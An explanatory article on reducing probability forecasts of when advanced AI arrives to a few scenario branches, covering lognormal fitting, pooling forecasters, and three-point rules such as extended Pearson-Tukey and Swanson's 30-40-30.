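# Reducing a forecast of when advanced AI arrives to a few scenario branches

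## What it means to replace a range of dates with a few branches

A forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some defined level, such as matching the best human experts at nearly all mental work, is usually a probability distribution, which shows a range of possible dates and how likely they are. People who plan around the forecast can rarely use the whole distribution. A team writing scenarios has time for three or four, and an analyst drawing a decision tree, a diagram in which each uncertain event splits into a few outcomes, has to put a definite date on each branch. Decision analysts call replacing a distribution with a few values and their probabilities *discretization*. They have done it since the late 1960s, mostly for business quantities such as oil reserves and project costs.

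AI arrival dates are harder to reduce to a few branches because the forecasts are so lopsided. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His probability reaches 50 percent in 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord finds roughly this shape, a steep early rise and a long late tail, in nearly every forecast he looks at, including his own.

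### One forecast in numbers

An invented forecast of the same shape makes the vocabulary easier to explain. (It is an example only, and nobody should read it as a prediction.) Let T be the number of years from 1 January 2027 until arrival, and suppose that T is *lognormal* with a median of 10 and a log standard deviation, written sigma, of 1. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. Here that means

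$$T = 10 \times e^{Z},$$

where Z comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The uncertainty therefore works by multiplication. A Z of +1 turns ten years into 27, and a Z of −1 turns ten years into 3.7. About two thirds of the probability lies between those values.

The *cumulative distribution* gives, for each date, the probability that arrival has happened by then. In the example it stands at 11 percent at the start of 2030, reaches 50 percent at the start of 2037 and creeps up to 90 percent in January 2063. A *percentile* is a point on the same curve, read from the other axis: start from a probability and look up the date. P10 is the date by which arrival has a 10 percent chance of having happened, so P10 is early and P90 is late. (Some oil-industry papers number percentiles the other way round, which causes a fair amount of grief.)

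| | Years from 1 January 2027 | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 1.9 | December 2028 | 5% |
| P10 | 2.8 | October 2029 | 10% |
| Mode | 3.7 | September 2030 | 16% |
| Median (P50) | 10 | January 2037 | 50% |
| Mean | 16.5 | June 2043 | 69% |
| P90 | 36.0 | January 2063 | 90% |
| P95 | 51.8 | October 2078 | 95% |

"The typical date" could mean any of three dates in this table, which are spread over almost thirteen years. The *mode* is the date around which probability is densest. The *median* splits the probability in half. The *mean* is the average of all possible waiting times, weighted by probability, and a minority of very late dates makes it much later. The latest tenth of the probability, everything after January 2063, accounts for 39 percent of the mean. In a symmetric bell curve, the three would coincide.

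Readers of AI forecasts need to ask whether a date is a mode or a median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes newspaper articles that compared the group's old modal year with a new median and reported the gap as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025 to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Measuring from the modal year, 2027, overstates that shift by about a year.

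The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. In the example, the variance is 467 and the standard deviation is 21.6 years, which is more than the mean of 16.5 years. Arrival can come at most 16.5 years before the mean, so most of the spread must come from later dates. *Skewness* measures how lopsided the distribution is. It is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution.

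The example has a skewness of 6.18, and lognormal skewness rises quickly with sigma. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) lists it as 0.78 at a sigma of 0.25, 1.75 at 0.5, 3.26 at 0.75 and 6.18 at 1. A sigma of 1 is not excessive for an AI forecast. Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years, compared with 3 to 36 years in the example.

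### What a branch is

A *branch* is one date that stands in for a range of dates, together with the probability that advanced AI arrives within that range.

McNamee and Celona's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (SmartOrg, 2021) illustrates this step with a semi-fictional maker of scientific instruments. The staff put a 25 percent chance on production costs below $300,000, 50 percent on costs between $300,000 and $500,000, and 25 percent on anything higher. The finished tree replaces the three ranges with single figures of $200,000, $400,000 and $600,000 and keeps the same probabilities. The $400,000 figure stands for the whole middle range, so its 50 percent is not the chance that costs will be exactly $400,000.

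Readers are more likely to make this mistake with dates than with costs. Suppose someone reduces the example forecast to three branches and labels the middle one "2037, 63%" (one common recipe puts that weight on the median). The chance of arrival during 2037 is only 3.8 percent, and even 2030, the most likely year, has only a 6.5 percent chance. The 63 percent is the probability of the whole middle stretch of the forecast, which runs from early 2031 to the middle of 2051 if each outer branch takes 18.5 percent. Recipes with fixed weights don't specify these boundaries, but there is no better way to interpret the 63 percent.

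Ord writes that academics may hope their audience takes a named year as a median, while most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five".

Using a few branches also loses information about the chance of arrival by a given date, and careful labelling cannot restore it. The cumulative distribution of the branches rises in steps. With the outer two branches of the example at P5 and P95, the cumulative probability stays at 18.5 percent from December 2028 until the end of 2036, jumps to 81.5 percent on 1 January 2037, and then stays flat for over forty years. Someone who used it to look up the chance of arrival by the start of 2036 would read 18.5 percent, when the original forecast gives 46 percent. A set of branches can reproduce many averages of a distribution and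 still miss its percentiles and extremes, a distinction Bickel and colleagues call "important and underappreciated", so calculating the chance of passing a particular threshold from the branches may not be justified. The chance of arrival before a particular year should be taken from the full curve.

### Why analysts accept the loss

Analysts use only a few branches mostly because each one takes work to evaluate. In the oil problems that Bickel and colleagues have in mind, one branch may require one run of a reservoir simulation. Branches also multiply when there is more than one uncertainty. In SmartOrg's textbook, a tree with five uncertain quantities and three branches on each has 243 paths, and every path needs a value at its end. Ten branches on each would make 100,000 paths.

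The obvious alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random dates from the full distribution. This is often sensible for a single calculation with a formula that is quick to compute. It gets unwieldy when a later decision depends on what people have learned by then. Bickel and colleagues describe a case in which a company sees a survey result, decides whether to drill, and only then discovers what the field is worth. If the analyst cannot write the expected worth as a formula of the survey result, the simulation may need a thousand draws of the worth for each of a thousand draws of the result, or a million in all, compared with nine combinations if each stage has three branches.

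Experts also have limited time. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, note that analysts commonly ask for only a few points on each probability curve, especially when they need many curves from busy managers.

The story takes the most work in a written scenario, so few teams will write one for each of ten different dates. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in many details that it knew were individually unlikely, down to the specific goals an AI system would end up with.

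### Three uses, three different demands

Some people want branches to calculate an *expected value*. They multiply how well a plan does on each branch by the branch's probability, then add up the results. For this, the branches have to produce the right averages. Robert Hammond and Eric Bickel, in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (2013), say that analysts usually judge a method by how well its branches match the mean, the variance and possibly the higher moments (averages of higher powers) of the original distribution.

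Matching the mean date is enough only if the plan's value changes linearly with the date. Suppose the loss from waiting grew with the square of the waiting time, T. In the example, the average of T squared is 739 and the square of the average T is 272, so an analyst who kept only the mean would underestimate the loss by almost two thirds. Such averages depend heavily on very late dates, so a good set of branches for this purpose may well need one in the 2070s.

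When the purpose is to give readers a few futures to think with, each date has to be one that readers can take seriously and the writers can fill with events. The accuracy of the average hardly matters, and the writers may attach no probabilities at all. *AI 2027* had one headline year, which was earlier than Kokotajlo's median at publication and four years earlier than Lifland's median of 2031. Lifland grants on AXRP that it is debatable whether "most likely" should mean the median or the mode. Either seems defensible for a story, provided the writers are open about which they chose. The drawback is that readers take the year for a prediction, as Forethought's article says many media outlets did.

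People who write several scenarios also want them to differ. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The think tank says it chose them because they are plausible and provide diverse starting points for policy.

To test whether a plan survives if AI comes very early or very late, the branches have to reach those extremes. The economist Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, sets out three cases for economic policymakers: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) within twenty years, and the same within five. He says only that each has more than a 10 percent chance. That leaves 70 percent of the probability unassigned, which is too much to calculate an expected value, but it is enough for a finance ministry to know that it should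 check whether its tax system would hold up in all three cases. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, which reports on a scenario exercise of December 2025, likewise gives policy implications for each scenario.

Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, giving 28 percent to the current one, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after, and 24 percent to everything later. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would mean preparing for a case that Kokotajlo thinks will probably not occur. It would also leave people unprepared for the early case and unable to take advantage of the late one. Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He sees roughly a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, and he no longer thinks the early case is a good enough reason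 not to write one.

### Which dates, and how much weight

Every method of discretization involves choosing which dates to keep and how much probability to give each. Adjusting one can make up for a poor choice of the other, but sometimes this misrepresents the original forecast.

Splitting the example forecast at its median gives two branches, each with a 50 percent probability. A natural date for each branch is the median of its half, which is P25 (early 2032) for the early branch and P75 (August 2046) for the late one. The average wait across the two branches is 12.4 years, compared with a mean of 16.5 years for the full forecast.

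One way to match the forecast's mean wait of 16.5 years is to move the branch dates. The average wait is 5.2 years in the early half of the forecast and 27.7 years in the late half, so branches in early 2032 and September 2054, still at 50 percent each, reproduce the mean exactly. The other way is to keep the original dates and raise the later branch's weight from 50 to 78 percent. This leaves 22 percent on the early branch, which represents half of the forecast's probability. An analyst who needs only the mean could use either method. But someone who published two scenarios with weights of 22 and 78 percent would be telling readers that arrival before 2037 is less than half as likely as the forecaster believes.

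## Preparing the arrival forecast before cutting it up

Both of those pairs of branches came from a curve with a known formula. Published AI forecasts usually give only two or three dates with percentages attached, so the analyst has to rebuild the rest of the curve before choosing branches from it. The steps, in order, are to decide which event is being forecast, collect the percentiles, turn dates into waiting times, record any chance of no arrival, fit a curve and check the fit. Most of this is rough arithmetic, except for the first step, which probably causes the largest errors.

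### Settling the event

"AI timelines" can refer to many events, which could be years apart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists several, including the date when a system gains a particular capability, the date when AI takes over AI research, and the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

The AI Futures Project alone forecasts at least three capability milestones. The earliest is the *automated coder*, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is the *superhuman AI researcher*, the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The third is *top-expert-dominating AI*, the group's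 name for the level of AI in the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord describes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a different event again. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, the panel forecast the year in which most of its own members would agree that such a system exists. (A footnote in the same article sets the bar at top human performance instead, so even one article can have two events under one label.)

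Any condition attached to the forecast is also part of the event being forecast. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A ministry considering its own restrictions has to move those dates later or treat a slowdown as a separate uncertainty.

### From dates to waiting times

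The analyst should write down every percentile the forecaster published, along with the date of the forecast, and subtract that date from each percentile to get a wait in years. The lognormal distribution here describes the length of the wait, so its formulas don't work on calendar years. In the running example, P90 is 36 years away and the median is 10 years away, a ratio of 3.6. Using the calendar years 2063 and 2037 instead would give a ratio of 1.01, which would imply almost no uncertainty.

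The starting date matters most when the waits are short. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was that the first general AI system would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced" on 8 November 2030. The quartiles (P25 and P75) were 26 March 2028 and October 2036. The wait until P25 is 1.4 years if counted from 26 October and 1.7 years, nearly a fifth longer, if counted from three months earlier. The wait until P75 hardly changes.

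Sometimes a percentile has already passed. Metaculus showed a lower quartile of 23 September 2026 for a "weakly general" AI system, about a month in the past, and a wait of minus one month has no logarithm. If the event hasn't happened, the usual fix is to remove the probability assigned to past dates and scale up the rest, which makes roughly the old 63rd percentile the new median. But some forecasters may think that an existing system will turn out to have met the criteria, and this fix would discard that belief.

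### Putting the missing probability back

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The quartiles, 2039, 2050 and 2065, apply only if it does. To get the plain chance of arrival by a given year, multiply:

$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{arrival by } t \mid \text{arrival before } 2100).$$

This turns the chances for 2039, 2050 and 2065 from 25, 50 and 75 percent into 20, 40 and 60 percent. The headline year of 2050 is therefore not the panel's unconditional median, which falls in about 2057. (The multiplication is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other.)

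The remaining 20 percent covers both "after 2100" and "never", so the analyst should record the horizon along with the number. Early in 2025, Metaculus users put 1.7 percent on dates after 25 December 2199 in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). That can't be compared directly with the panel's 20 percent, which would include a system that arrived in 2150, while the 1.7 percent would not.

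### Reading sigma from two percentiles

A lognormal distribution needs two numbers, the median and sigma. If the forecaster published P50 and P90, as waiting times, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(P90/P50)}{1.28}.$$

The 1.28 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 90th percentile. For the running example, ln(36/10) is 1.28, so sigma is 1. With quartiles, the calculation uses P75 in place of P90 and 0.674 in place of 1.28. In general, any two percentiles will do:

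$$\sigma = \frac{\ln T_b - \ln T_a}{z_b - z_a},$$

where the z's are the matching positions on the bell curve, for instance 0.253 for the 60th percentile and 0.842 for the 80th.

The AI Futures Project explained, in answer to a reader's question, that growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers is slower further into the future. The same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed therefore spreads over more calendar years if arrival is late. This gives some reason to expect a long right tail, but it doesn't favor the lognormal in particular, so the fit still needs checking.

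### Checking the fit

The quickest check is to calculate sigma again from the early side, as ln(P50/P10) divided by 1.28. In a lognormal the two answers agree.

A lognormal distribution does not fit Ord's own forecast, which has a median about 12 years away and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. The late side of the interval gives a sigma of 1.65, while the early side gives 1.08. A compromise sigma of 1.37 around the same median would produce an interval of 2 to 69 years, which ends about 30 years earlier than his.

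An easy repair is to keep both values of sigma, using 1.08 for dates before the median and 1.65 for dates after it. This curve passes through all three of Ord's percentiles. Its mean wait is 48 years, against 31 years for the compromise, so the choice of curve alone moves the mean by 17 years. Another repair is to use a lognormal with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1.78, and start it two years late. This also matches the three percentiles almost exactly, but it rules out arrival in the first two years, and the analyst would need a reason to believe that.

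When there are more than three percentiles, we can plot the logarithm of each wait against its z. Points from a lognormal lie on a straight line whose slope is sigma. The institute's panel provides four points once the missing 20 percent is added back (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent by 2039, 2050, 2065 and 2100). If we count the waits from the survey and take each of the first three years at its midpoint, the slopes between neighbouring points are 1.03, 0.95 and 1.07. A lognormal with a median of 31 years and a sigma of 1.02 comes within a percentage point of all four.

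It is better to fit the unconditional points than the conditional quartiles. For the same panel, fitting the conditional quartiles gives quite different results, with a sigma of 0.90 on the early side and 0.72 on the late side, because the condition removes everything after 2100 and so compresses the late half.

A good fit over the published range is not evidence that the curve is right outside it. The panel's fitted curve has its P90 in about 2140, forty years after the last date in the question. A curve that stopped rising in 2100 and put the remaining 20 percent on "never" would pass through the same four points. The choice between the two curves doesn't affect an early branch, but it could put a late branch in the twenty-second century or leave it with no date.

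Older Metaculus figures can be used to test how well a lognormal fits the far tail. In December 2024, Metaculus had a median of January 2032 for general AI and quartiles of July 2027 and April 2043. The early and late sigmas are 1.47 and 1.42, close enough to pass the first check. A lognormal with those values puts between 1 and 1.5 percent of the probability after 2199, but Metaculus's users had put 2.7 percent there. The extra probability may come from users who think general AI will never arrive, or the tail may be heavier than a lognormal's. A percentage point or so hardly affects the median, but it can change the mean a great deal because the dates are so far away.

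### What the current forecasts look like

The table shows the results of applying these steps to the most recent figures from three groups. "Early" and "late" are the sigmas from the two sides of the median, and a dash means the headline figures don't include that number.

| Forecast | Event | Made | Published figures | Implied sigma | No-arrival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | If before 2100: P25 2039, P50 2050, P75 2065 | 0.90 early, 0.72 late; 1.02 unconditionally | 20% by 2100 |
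| Metaculus | First general AI system announced | Late October 2026 | P25 March 2028, P50 November 2030, P75 October 2036 | 1.55 early, 1.34 late | 1.7% after 2199 (early 2025) |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder, at full technical speed | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 1.54, with no way to check | — |
| AI Futures Project, range across authors | Top-expert-dominating AI, with no deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Not enough figures | — |

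The forecasts in this table are for different kinds of AI, so different dates don't necessarily mean that the forecasters disagree. An automated coder would probably come well before an AI that beats top experts at everything, so Halstead's dates ought to be earlier than the others. Definitions don't explain all of the gap, though. The institute's experts give much later dates than the AI Futures forecasters, even though their standard, a 90th-percentile professional, is easier to meet than a top expert. The limit on cost and the need for a commercial product might add some years to the experts' dates, and the experts also answered six months earlier. But the two groups seem to disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve.

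The Metaculus sigmas depend on the starting date and would fall to 1.40 and 1.29 if the predictions were really from late July. With either date, the uncertainty is wider relative to the wait than in the running example, even though the median is only four years away.

Halstead's row comes from the AI Futures Project's August update. The group's model, run with his settings, gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. In the fitted lognormal, this moves the median about half a year later, to late 2028, and raises sigma from roughly 1.2 to 1.54. A two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly, so the usual check is unavailable. The simplest alternative is to show Halstead a date that the curve implies but he didn't publish. The fitted P10, for example,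 is in December 2026, less than four months after he made the forecast. If he thinks that absurd, the lognormal is wrong at the early end.

The forecast in the last row is the newest and the hardest to use. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive during 2027, whereas Lifland's earlier median was about 2030. Their main reason was a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so few outsiders can judge the estimate. Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but still put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher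 arriving in 2027 at under 50 percent.

A probability for a single date barely constrains the late tail. The most cautious author gives a 35 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The 90th percentile would then fall in late 2032 with a sigma of 1, but in late 2040 with a sigma of 1.5. Anyone who builds a late branch from that one probability is therefore relying mostly on their own assumption about the spread.

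### Pooling several forecasters

Planners often want to combine several people's forecasts into one curve. They can average the probabilities at each date or the dates at each percentile, and the two methods can give very different results.

Suppose two equally weighted forecasts of the wait for advanced AI are lognormal with a sigma of 0.5, one with a median of 3 years and the other with a median of 30 years.

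| | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Probabilities averaged | Dates averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P10 (years) | 1.6 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| P25 | 2.1 | 21.4 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| P50 | 3.0 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| P75 | 4.2 | 42.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
| P90 | 5.7 | 56.9 | 45.7 | 31.3 |
| Chance within 5 years | 85% | under 0.1% | 42% | 0.8% |

Both pooled curves have a mean of 18.7 years, because each method gives the average of the two forecasters' means. The standard deviation is 20 years when the probabilities are averaged and 10 years when the dates are. The bottom row matters more to a planner. One of the two forecasters thinks arrival within five years is very likely, but averaging the dates gives it a pooled probability of less than one percent.

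Averaging the probabilities produces a curve with two humps, near 2 and 23 years. The chance of arrival between years 6 and 15 is only 8 percent, yet the median, 9.5 years, falls in that range. A method that gives the most weight to the median branch would therefore emphasize a date that both forecasters consider unlikely. Averaging the dates instead gives a 40 percent chance of arrival in the same nine years, a figure that neither forecaster believes.

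The quick check for a lognormal misses the two humps. Sigma calculated from P10, P50 and P90 is 1.23 on both sides of the median, so the curve passes. But sigma calculated from the quartiles is 1.71 on both sides. When a forecast comes from a group, it is worth comparing the quartile sigma with the P10–P90 sigma, as well as the early side with the late side. If the quartile and P10–P90 sigmas differ this much, the analyst should drop the single lognormal and keep the two curves with their weights.

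Averaging dates is reasonable when forecasters agree on how AI will develop and differ only in small judgements. If their medians are 9 and 11 years, for example, it makes little difference whether the planner averages dates or probabilities. But when forecasters fall into opposed camps, averaging probabilities is the right method, because the planner is mainly uncertain about which camp is correct. The planner then has to justify the weight given to each camp, even if the weights are equal, because equal weights assume both camps are equally likely to be right.

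Both approaches are in use. For its August update, the AI Futures Project predicted the arrival of the automated coder with three methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on company revenue, and on the length of tasks AI can complete. Each author then weighted the three distributions and mixed them, which averages probabilities. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey on AI and economic growth by Ezra Karger's team. The team's range runs from the median of everyone's 10th percentiles to the median of everyone's 90th percentiles. This is closer to averaging dates, and it can hide a minority's view. If 60 people held the late forecast above and 40 held the early one, every such median would be the late group's figure, and the chance of arrival within five years would look negligible, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 34 percent. The Forecasting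 Research Institute's article doesn't specify which kind of median its quartiles are, so the panel could still be split even if a smooth curve fits them.

A single forecaster's forecast can also have two humps. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting in the AI Futures model, which controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Someone torn between two values of that setting would have a hump for each. The AI Futures Project added its other two methods partly because people disagreed so strongly about this setting, and in August all three methods gave similar dates, which is some evidence that its forecast has one main hump. An analyst who gets a forecast from a model should still find the setting that moves the date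 most, and compare the curves for values on each side of the disagreement before fitting anything to the whole forecast.

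## Three-point rules that use fixed percentiles

The quickest way to turn a forecast into branches is to take the dates at three fixed percentiles and give them fixed weights. The percentiles and weights are the same whatever the forecast's shape, and analysts don't need to fit a curve if the forecaster has already published those three dates. *Extended Pearson-Tukey* puts weights of 18.5, 63 and 18.5 percent on P5, P50 and P95. *Swanson's rule* puts 30, 40 and 30 percent on P10, P50 and P90. The *25-50-25 rule* puts 25, 50 and 25 percent on the same percentiles as Swanson's rule.

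The two rules based on P10 and P90 are the most popular. On its page about *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, the consultancy Strategic Decisions Group says that analysts use weights like these on most projects. They also look convenient for AI forecasts, because forecasters who publish a range often give those percentiles. But the people who devised the rules had much less skewed quantities in mind, and two of the three rules began as formulas for the mean that didn't involve branches.

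### Where the rules came from

The statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey published the oldest formula in 1965. They wanted to estimate a distribution's mean from a few percentiles, so they tried many formulas on 96 shapes for which they had printed tables, and settled on

$$\text{mean} \approx 0.185 \times P5 + 0.630 \times P50 + 0.185 \times P95.$$

Bickel and colleagues report that the rule worked well except on highly skewed distributions. Pearson and Tukey recommended it only for estimating the mean. They had a separate, more laborious five-percentile procedure for the standard deviation.

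Roy Swanson, an Exxon geologist who had moved into exploration economics, proposed in a 1972 internal memo estimating the average size of an oil field as 0.3 × P10 + 0.4 × P50 + 0.3 × P90. He apparently proposed it because it had worked on the fields he knew. R. E. Megill, who first published the formula, warned readers in 1977 not to use it on highly skewed lognormal distributions. Hurst, Brown and Swanson (2000), in *Swanson's 30-40-30 rule*, call it a good approximation for "modestly skewed distributions" and credit Bill James, also of Exxon, with a theoretical justification.

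The 25-50-25 rule came from the Stanford Research Institute, where Jim Matheson and his colleagues divided distributions into a bottom quarter, a middle half and a top quarter, and represented each part by its mean. On a normal distribution, the outer means fall at P10.2 and P89.8. The institute rounded these to P10 and P90 and began using them for everything. Former staff founded Strategic Decisions Group, which taught the rule to hundreds of people in the oil industry. McNamee and Celona, who worked there, included it in their textbook but warned that it was only for the early stages of an analysis and that the analyst should choose branches "more carefully later on!" According to Bickel and colleagues, most users have forgotten the warning, and some companies require either this rule or Swanson's for valuing projects.

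In 1983, Keefer and Bodily turned the two formulas for the mean into sets of branches by treating the weights as probabilities. They argued that a plan's value is also an uncertain quantity. If the plan is worth less the later AI arrives, its value at the P5 date is the P95 of its value distribution. A formula that estimates the mean of almost any distribution from its P5, P50 and P95 should therefore also estimate the plan's expected value, which is what people usually want branches for.

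The argument depends on the formulas working for "almost any distribution". In the running example, extended Pearson-Tukey gives an average squared wait of 560 instead of 739, because the squared wait is much more skewed than the wait itself. Bickel and colleagues object that a formula for the mean may misrepresent everything else about a distribution, so strictly speaking Swanson's formula does not belong in a decision tree.

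### The condition behind the weights

The weights look arbitrary, but nearly all of them follow from one condition. Take the standard normal quantity Z that lies behind the running example, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Put branches at −z, 0 and +z, with weights w, 1 − 2w and w. The mean of the branches is 0 whatever w is, because they are symmetric. Their variance is the weighted average of the squared values, 2wz², so the branches preserve the variance when

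$$2wz^2 = 1.$$

Once we have picked the outer percentiles, this fixes the weight w on each. At P5 and P95, z is 1.645 and w is 0.185, which is Pearson and Tukey's weight. At P10 and P90, z is 1.282 and w is 0.304, which Swanson's rule rounds to 0.30.

We can also choose z so that the branches match the average fourth power of Z, which is 3 for a standard normal. That requires 2wz⁴ = 3. Dividing this by the first condition gives z² = 3, which puts the outer branches at P4.2 and P95.8 with weights of one sixth each. Decision analysts call this the three-point *Gaussian quadrature* of the normal distribution. In the late 1980s, D'Errico and Zaino proposed using it as a shortcut for other distributions. They also proposed a rule with equal weights on P11, P50 and P89, which satisfies the variance condition almost exactly.

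| Rule | Outer percentiles | Weight that preserves the variance | Weight used | Share of a normal's variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal quadrature | P4.2, P95.8 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | P5, P95 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 100.1% |
| Swanson's rule | P10, P90 | 0.304 | 0.300 | 98.5% |
| 25-50-25 rule | P10, P90 | 0.304 | 0.250 | 82.1% |
| Equal thirds | P11, P89 | 0.332 | 0.333 | 100.3% |

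Unlike the other rules, the 25-50-25 rule loses 18 percent of the variance even on a normal distribution, the shape it was designed for. To preserve the full variance with weights of 25 percent, the outer branches would have to be at P7.9 and P92.1.

AI forecasts are not normal, so it isn't obvious why a condition about normal distributions should matter to them. The link is that percentiles survive a change of scale. The P90 of T in the running example is 10 × e^z, where z is the P90 of Z. More generally, we can write any continuous uncertain wait as T = g(Z) for some increasing function g, and the branches for T are then the branches for Z passed through g. If g is smooth enough to expand as a Taylor series around 0, the true mean is

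$$E[g(Z)] = g(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(0) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,g''''(0) + \dots$$

and the mean of the three branches is

$$g(0) + \tfrac{2wz^2}{2}\,g''(0) + \tfrac{2wz^4}{24}\,g''''(0) + \dots$$

The odd terms cancel in both. The second derivative of g measures how sharply g bends, and this bending produces mild skew. Any rule with 2wz² = 1 gets the second-derivative term exactly right. Its errors start with the fourth derivative, which matters only when the skew is strong. Keefer and Bodily mention that Keefer and Stephen Pollock had already suggested a Taylor series to explain why the Pearson-Tukey formula is so robust.

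The same algebra shows why Swanson's rule should work on mildly skewed distributions, as Hurst and colleagues claim, so Bickel and colleagues seem too harsh in saying that it has no theoretical justification for any distribution except the normal. But the algebra gives no reason to trust the rule on strongly skewed distributions.

### The rules applied to the example forecast

In the running example, P5 is 1.93 years away, the median is 10 and P95 is 51.80. Extended Pearson-Tukey estimates the mean wait as

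$$0.185 \times 1.93 + 0.630 \times 10 + 0.185 \times 51.80 = 16.24 \text{ years.}$$

The true mean is 16.49 years, so the rule is three months short. Swanson's rule is ten months short, and the 25-50-25 rule is 21 months short.

| Rule | Branch dates | Mean wait (years) | Mean date | Error | Random draws needed to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | — | 16.49 | June 2043 | — | — |
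| Normal quadrature | October 2028, January 2037, July 2083 | 16.38 | May 2043 | −0.6% | 161,943 |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | December 2028, January 2037, October 2078 | 16.24 | March 2043 | −1.5% | 29,499 |
| Equal thirds | December 2029, January 2037, February 2061 | 15.68 | September 2042 | −4.9% | 2,722 |
| Swanson's rule | October 2029, January 2037, January 2063 | 15.64 | August 2042 | −5.1% | 2,495 |
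| 25-50-25 rule | October 2029, January 2037, January 2063 | 14.70 | September 2041 | −10.8% | 560 |

The last column, from Bickel and colleagues, gives the number of random draws a Monte Carlo simulation would need to have a 95 percent chance of estimating the mean more accurately than each rule. A simulation can need nearly thirty thousand draws to improve on three well-chosen dates, at least for the mean. These figures hold for any lognormal with a sigma of 1.

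The Taylor series shows where the errors come from. The true mean is 10 + 5 + 1.25 + 0.24, where the last figure covers all the later terms. Swanson's rule gives 10 + 4.93 + 0.67 + 0.04, so most of its shortfall is in the fourth-derivative term. The 25-50-25 rule gives 10 + 4.11 + 0.56 + 0.03. Half of its shortfall comes from the second term and isn't caused by strong skew, since the rule also loses 18 percent of the variance on a normal distribution.

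Extended Pearson-Tukey gets 9.6 of its 16.2 years from the P95 branch, 2078, so its accuracy depends on a good P95. Keefer and Bodily concede that people find P5 and P95 harder to judge than percentiles nearer the middle, and suggest Swanson's rule for analysts worried about this. If the forecaster in the example put P95 more than about three years too early, extended Pearson-Tukey would be no more accurate than Swanson's rule with an exact P10 and P90. Most AI forecasters don't publish a P95, so the analyst has to read it off the tail of a fitted curve, where the fit is least reliable.

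The rules do worse on a real forecast with a longer tail. Toby Ord's forecast has a P10, median and P90 of about 3, 12 and 100 years. Swanson's rule uses only these three values and gives a mean wait of 35.7 years, about twelve years less than the 48-year mean of the two-sigma curve fitted earlier. Extended Pearson-Tukey, using P5 and P95 from that curve, gives 42 years. The right mean could be quite different from 48 years, but a rule that stops at P90 gives the same result however long the tail is beyond it.

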